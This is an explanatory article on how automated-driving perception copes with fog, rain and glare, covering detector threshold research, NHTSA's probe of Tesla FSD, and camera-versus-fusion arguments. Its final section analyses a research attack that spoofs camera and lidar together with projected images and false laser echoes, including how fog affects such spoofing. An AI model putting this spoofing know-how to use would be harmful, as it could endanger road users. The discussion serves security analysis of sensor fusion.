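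| Distance at which the system confirms an obstacle | Highest speed at which the car can stop in time |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 105 km/h |
| 60 m | 80 km/h |
| 40 m | 64 km/h |
| 20 m | 43 km/h |
| 10 m | 28 km/h |

A car that can confirm obstacles only within 20 metres should not drive at motorway speed. But if it suddenly slows to 43 km/h, a driver behind may hit it.

The car can also hand control to the driver, which works better for a dirty lens than for fog. When mud covers a camera, the driver can still see through a clean windscreen, but fog obscures the driver's view too. The warning also has to come early. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take over, a car at 100 km/h travels 139 metres in that time.

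A driverless car has nobody to take over, so if slowing down isn't enough, it has to find a safe place to stop. Stopping in a traffic lane in dense fog could be more dangerous than continuing slowly.

False alarms matter because each of these responses has drawbacks and because people tend to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. If the software checks the camera once a second and wrongly reports a fault in one check out of 10,000, the driver gets a false warning roughly every three hours.

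### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

A system can also respond to bad weather by accepting detections with lower confidence. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, from November 2026, measures how many more false detections this causes. The researchers left the YOLOv8x detector unchanged and chose its confidence threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method that keeps an average error within a chosen limit.

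The method needs labelled pictures from each kind of weather. For every picture, it calculates the share of objects that the detector misses at a given threshold. R is the average of these shares over n pictures, and α is the budget, here 20%. The method then picks the highest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term is a safety margin. It has the same effect as adding one more picture in which the detector misses everything. With 128 pictures, roughly the number the researchers used for fog, R can be at most 19.4%. With ten pictures, it can be at most 12%. With only three, no threshold qualifies.

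This guarantees that the expected share of missed objects in a new picture is at most 20%, but only if the new picture is comparable to a random draw from the same pool as the calibration pictures. Real weather often breaks this condition because it persists. If today's fog is denser than in the calibration pictures, the system may miss more than 20% of objects for the whole trip.

Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the average share of objects missed. Suppose every picture shows nine nearby cars and one distant pedestrian. A detector that finds every car but never the pedestrian misses 10% of the objects, which is well within the allowed rate.

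The researchers tested the thresholds on DAWN, the collection of bad-weather pictures from the web, and on BDD100K:

| Test pictures | Pictures used to set the threshold | Objects missed | False reports per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN: fog, rain, snow or sand | Same weather | 19% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| DAWN: fog | All four kinds together | 25% | – |
| BDD100K: night | Clear days | 28% to 36% | – |
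| BDD100K: night | Same conditions | Within the 20% budget | 43 to 117 |

A single threshold for all weather exceeded the budget in fog in 98% of 200 random splits of the pictures. Separate thresholds solved that problem with a tolerable number of false reports on DAWN, but at night they produced 117 per picture, or about 3,500 per second at 30 frames per second. Some of these are probably badly placed boxes around real objects, and a tracker would discard others that appear only briefly, but a car could not brake for even a small fraction of them.

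Lower thresholds can't recover every object, because the detector produced no matching box for 11% to 18% of them even when the researchers kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001. The car also has to identify the weather, and the researchers' camera-based weather classifiers could not reliably recognize fog.

The researchers therefore propose letting the manufacturer state how many false reports it would accept to avoid one miss. If that number is λ and a box has probability p of being real, the expected loss is λp for discarding the box and 1 − p for keeping it. Keeping the box is the better choice if p is at least 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 10, that means keeping every box with at least a 9.1% chance of being real.

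Under this rule, setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather barely changed the combined penalty for misses and false reports, which was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. The reason to use weather-specific thresholds is therefore to control the miss rate in each condition. The estimated probabilities were also too low in fog, where 17% of the boxes at the 9.1% cut-off were real. The researchers have not yet run the main tests of the new rule.

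### Nine crashes in poor visibility

The US regulator NHTSA is investigating late warnings in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility.

By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation. On the same day, NHTSA opened an Engineering Analysis with a second document of the same title (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first stage, and six more recent incidents that may be related. An Engineering Analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall (Electrek,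 2026).

The suspected defect is in Tesla's degradation detection. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the degradation detection gave the driver too little warning or none.

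Tesla began developing an update to this software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, so it would probably not have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

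The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is hard to interpret without knowing how far these cars drove on FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA also believes that crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying them consistently.

### The "Radar Saves Us" document

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests, several of which concern the limits of a system without radar. NHTSA asks how far away each version of FSD since 2020 could detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks which conditions the system cannot detect, and how long the system takes to detect a problem and alert the driver. An engineer could use those distances and times to calculate a safe speed, as in the stopping table above.

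In Request 4, NHTSA asks for emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla submitted during the first stage. NHTSA considers the document "particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system cannot do. The document does not appear to be public. Its title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it could refer to one narrow test or to an argument that Tesla later rejected.

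NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" driver alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. One is Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", a reply to a post that described FSD as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

NHTSA also asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the number of missed objects. Choosing a confidence threshold involves the same trade-off.

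Tesla has said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare, and NHTSA wants the test results. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw measurements instead of a processed picture, which could preserve detail that processing discards. However, raw measurements could not recover detail from a saturated pixel or remove the random noise that fog adds.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about the radar document, photon-counting and the details of the crashes. Tesla had already received two extensions in a separate investigation of traffic violations by cars using FSD, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026).

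As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public reply from Tesla, no recall and no decision to close the case. Tesla may well have replied privately, since companies can ask NHTSA to keep their answers confidential. A machine-written Chinese article from 5 December, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首* (试驾备忘录, 2026), also reports no outcome of the investigation. It says that version 15 of FSD, released in November, changed how the car controls its speed in bad weather. That is a sensible response to poor visibility, but the article's only evidence is drivers' accounts of their experiences in fog, which Musk endorsed.

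### How other sensors cope with fog, rain and snow

Lidar also uses light, so fog impairs it too. Its pulses have to cross the fog twice, and the share that returns is exp(−2βd), where β is the extinction coefficient and d the distance. Fog droplets are larger than the wavelength of a typical lidar, so β is about the same as for visible light. The echo also weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose a lidar can just detect a person in dark clothes at 200 metres in clear air. Its range in fog is then the distance at which (200/d)² × exp(−2βd) = 1:

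| Visibility | Range of the lidar | Contrast left for a camera at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 134 m | 67% |
| 150 m | 60 m | 30% |
| 100 m | 48 m | 24% |
| 50 m | 31 m | 16% |

Lidar loses most of its range in dense fog, so it can't replace a camera impaired by fog. But it measures distance directly and works in the dark, and oncoming headlights affect it much less than they affect a camera.

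Fog barely affects car radar because the waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, but even heavy rain weakens the echo from an object 60 metres away by only a quarter, very roughly. In spray tests by Walz and colleagues, the radar tracked the car ahead throughout, while the camera and the lidars had serious trouble.

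Radar's weakness is its coarse resolution. A radar that can separate objects 3 degrees apart can't distinguish two objects 60 metres away if they are less than about 3 metres apart. A pedestrian next to a parked car may therefore appear as part of the car. Echoes from bridges, signs and manhole covers also make it hard to tell which stationary objects are in the way.

Thermal cameras record the heat that objects emit, at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres. These wavelengths are similar to or longer than the diameter of many fog droplets, so thermal cameras often have a longer range in fog than ordinary cameras, though the advantage shrinks as the droplets get larger. People stand out well against a cold background. But water and ordinary glass block these wavelengths, so a water drop on the cover is opaque, and the camera can't work behind a normal windscreen.

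| Sensor | Fog | Rain and spray | Snow | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Loses contrast with distance | Suffers most from drops on the lens | Flakes hide objects briefly; settled snow hides markings | Direct measurement of distance |
| Lidar | Loses range | Can report spray as a solid object | Picks up echoes from flakes | Colour |
| Radar | Barely affected | Slightly weaker echoes | Little affected by dry snow in the air | Fine detail |
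| Thermal camera | Often better than an ordinary camera | Blocked by drops on the cover | Shows warm people well | Most signs and lane markings |

Wet snow or ice on the cover can impair any of these sensors, so one storm can disable several at once.

### The argument for cameras alone

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. According to 试驾备忘录, Musk's main argument is that sensors can contradict each other and confuse the system, which is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. Tesla put its own high-precision radar in some Model S and Model X cars but later gave it up, arguing that adding radar lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio.

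Whether adding a sensor makes an estimate noisier depends on how the software combines the measurements. Suppose a camera's estimate of a pedestrian's distance is typically wrong by 6 metres and a radar's by 0.5 metres. A simple average would typically be wrong by 3 metres, which is much worse than the radar alone. If the software weights each estimate by its reliability, the typical error is just under 0.5 metres.

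In theory, an extra sensor never has to make the estimate worse, because the software can give it almost no weight. But the right weights change with the weather, and the software may not have the correct values. A radar ghost also differs from random noise, because the radar may report a nonexistent object very precisely. Musk's argument is a reasonable warning about badly designed fusion, but it doesn't show that good fusion is impossible.

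The second argument is that Tesla can learn from its customers' driving. In one of the statements that NHTSA lists, Tesla says its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. Bijelic and colleagues report that thick fog occurs in only 0.01% of driving in North America. Even at that rate, the fleet would drive through about 20,000 miles of thick fog every day, which is more than any test programme could match.

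But raw driving data doesn't include labels for the objects a network missed. A person or another system has to find and label these errors, and Tesla told NHTSA that it had trouble consistently identifying even the crashes. More data also can't help a network detect a car that left no trace in the image.

The third argument against lidar is cost, but it is somewhat weaker than it was. 试驾备忘录 reports that a lidar costs about 1,000 yuan (about $140) in China and that cars priced around 100,000 yuan now carry one. Manufacturers still have to pay for installation, calibration, cleaning and extra computing, but the sensor's price is no longer a strong reason to leave it out.

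### The argument for several sensors

The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026) reports that competitors and many experts have warned that cameras alone may not be reliable enough, especially in poor visibility. Most leading Chinese carmakers treat lidar as a safety reserve. 试驾备忘录 cites a lidar specialist's argument that although dangerous road conditions are rare for the industry, they are a certainty for the driver who meets them.

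The technical argument is that different sensors fail for different reasons. Suppose that in fog a camera misses a pedestrian 30% of the time and a radar 20%, independently. Both miss the pedestrian only 6% of the time. However, the car benefits only if it brakes when either sensor detects something, and then it also brakes for the false detections of both. If it waits for both to agree, it misses the pedestrian 44% of the time, which is worse than either sensor alone. Musk describes this conflict, and adding sensors does not remove it.

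The strongest real-world evidence for cars with several kinds of sensors comes from Waymo, whose own analyses report that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A peer-reviewed study of its crash rates, which Electrek mentions, covered 56.7 million driverless miles. These results show that a car with cameras, lidar and radar can be very safe, but they don't show how much the extra sensors contribute, because Waymo also uses different software, limits where its cars drive and sometimes pauses service in bad weather.

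Tesla's own statistics don't resolve the question either. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and described the safety figures Tesla uses to promote FSD as apparently misleading and incomplete. Even if the figures were accurate, using them would mean comparing a supervised system with a driverless one.

A fairer comparison would use the same make of car with and without radar, in the same weather. Tesla may have the data, because it sold similar cars before and after it dropped radar in 2021. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any validation in poor visibility, whether from before or after the change. The public evidence is indirect. Reports of unexpected braking in Teslas coincided with the switch, but NHTSA did not establish that the missing radar caused the braking.

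### When two sensors report the same false object

Sensor fusion should make attacks harder, because a poster on the road produces no matching cluster of lidar points. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) reviews earlier attacks that disturb one sensor badly enough to mislead the combined result, and a 3D-printed object that fools a camera and a lidar at once. It proposes deceiving the two sensors separately, so that each reports the same object in the same place.

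In principle, the attacker would use an infrared projection to create the image and false laser echoes to create the lidar points. The two have to line up in space, so the attacker needs a good estimate of how the car's camera and lidar are positioned relative to each other. They also have to arrive within tens of milliseconds of each other and keep matching as the car moves. Strong sunlight would weaken the projection.

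Khan and Hasan built none of this equipment. They edited 400 recorded scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, adding an image of a car or pedestrian and a matching cluster of points 20 to 40 metres ahead. They then ran a pipeline built around PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar points, and counted a success if it reported the right class in the right place with a score above 0.5:

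| False object | Successes | Average score when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 176 of 200 (88%) | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 (83%) | 0.56 |
| Both | 342 of 400 (85.5%) | 0.66 |

The pedestrian results are fragile. The median score was 0.56, so a threshold of 0.6 would reject more than half of the successful pedestrians.

A larger problem is that the paper has no test with the false lidar points alone. Khan and Hasan took their false objects from real cars and pedestrians in other scenes, so it isn't surprising that a network trained on such objects detected them. If the lidar points alone would have fooled the system 85% of the time, the matching image added nothing and the camera was not acting as a check. Tests with the image alone, and with an image and points in different places, would show whether agreement between the sensors matters. The study shows that this pipeline accepts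 well-made false data, but not that an attacker could produce such data on a road.

Khan and Hasan did not test rain or fog, which would affect the two halves of the attack differently. The lidar's own light crosses the fog twice, out to an object and back, while a false pulse from an attacker's laser crosses it only once. If the attacker stands 40 metres away in fog with 100 metres of visibility, about 30% of the false pulse reaches the car, compared with 9% of the lidar's light returning from a real object at the same distance. In heavy rain, the figures are 89% and 80%, a much smaller difference. By this simple calculation, fog weakens false echoes less than real ones, although it may also scatter the attacker's beam and make it harder to aim.

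Rain also creates false echoes, as the spray tests showed. Software that removes scattered echoes from droplets might also remove a sparse cluster of false points, but it could miss a dense one.

Fog would wash out the projected image like any other, which should make a coordinated attack harder. But a fusion system may also give the camera less weight when fog makes it unreliable. If the system then accepts an obstacle that only the lidar detects, the attacker no longer needs the projection. Radar would be a better check in those conditions, because it works well in fog and neither an infrared projector nor a false laser pulse affects it.
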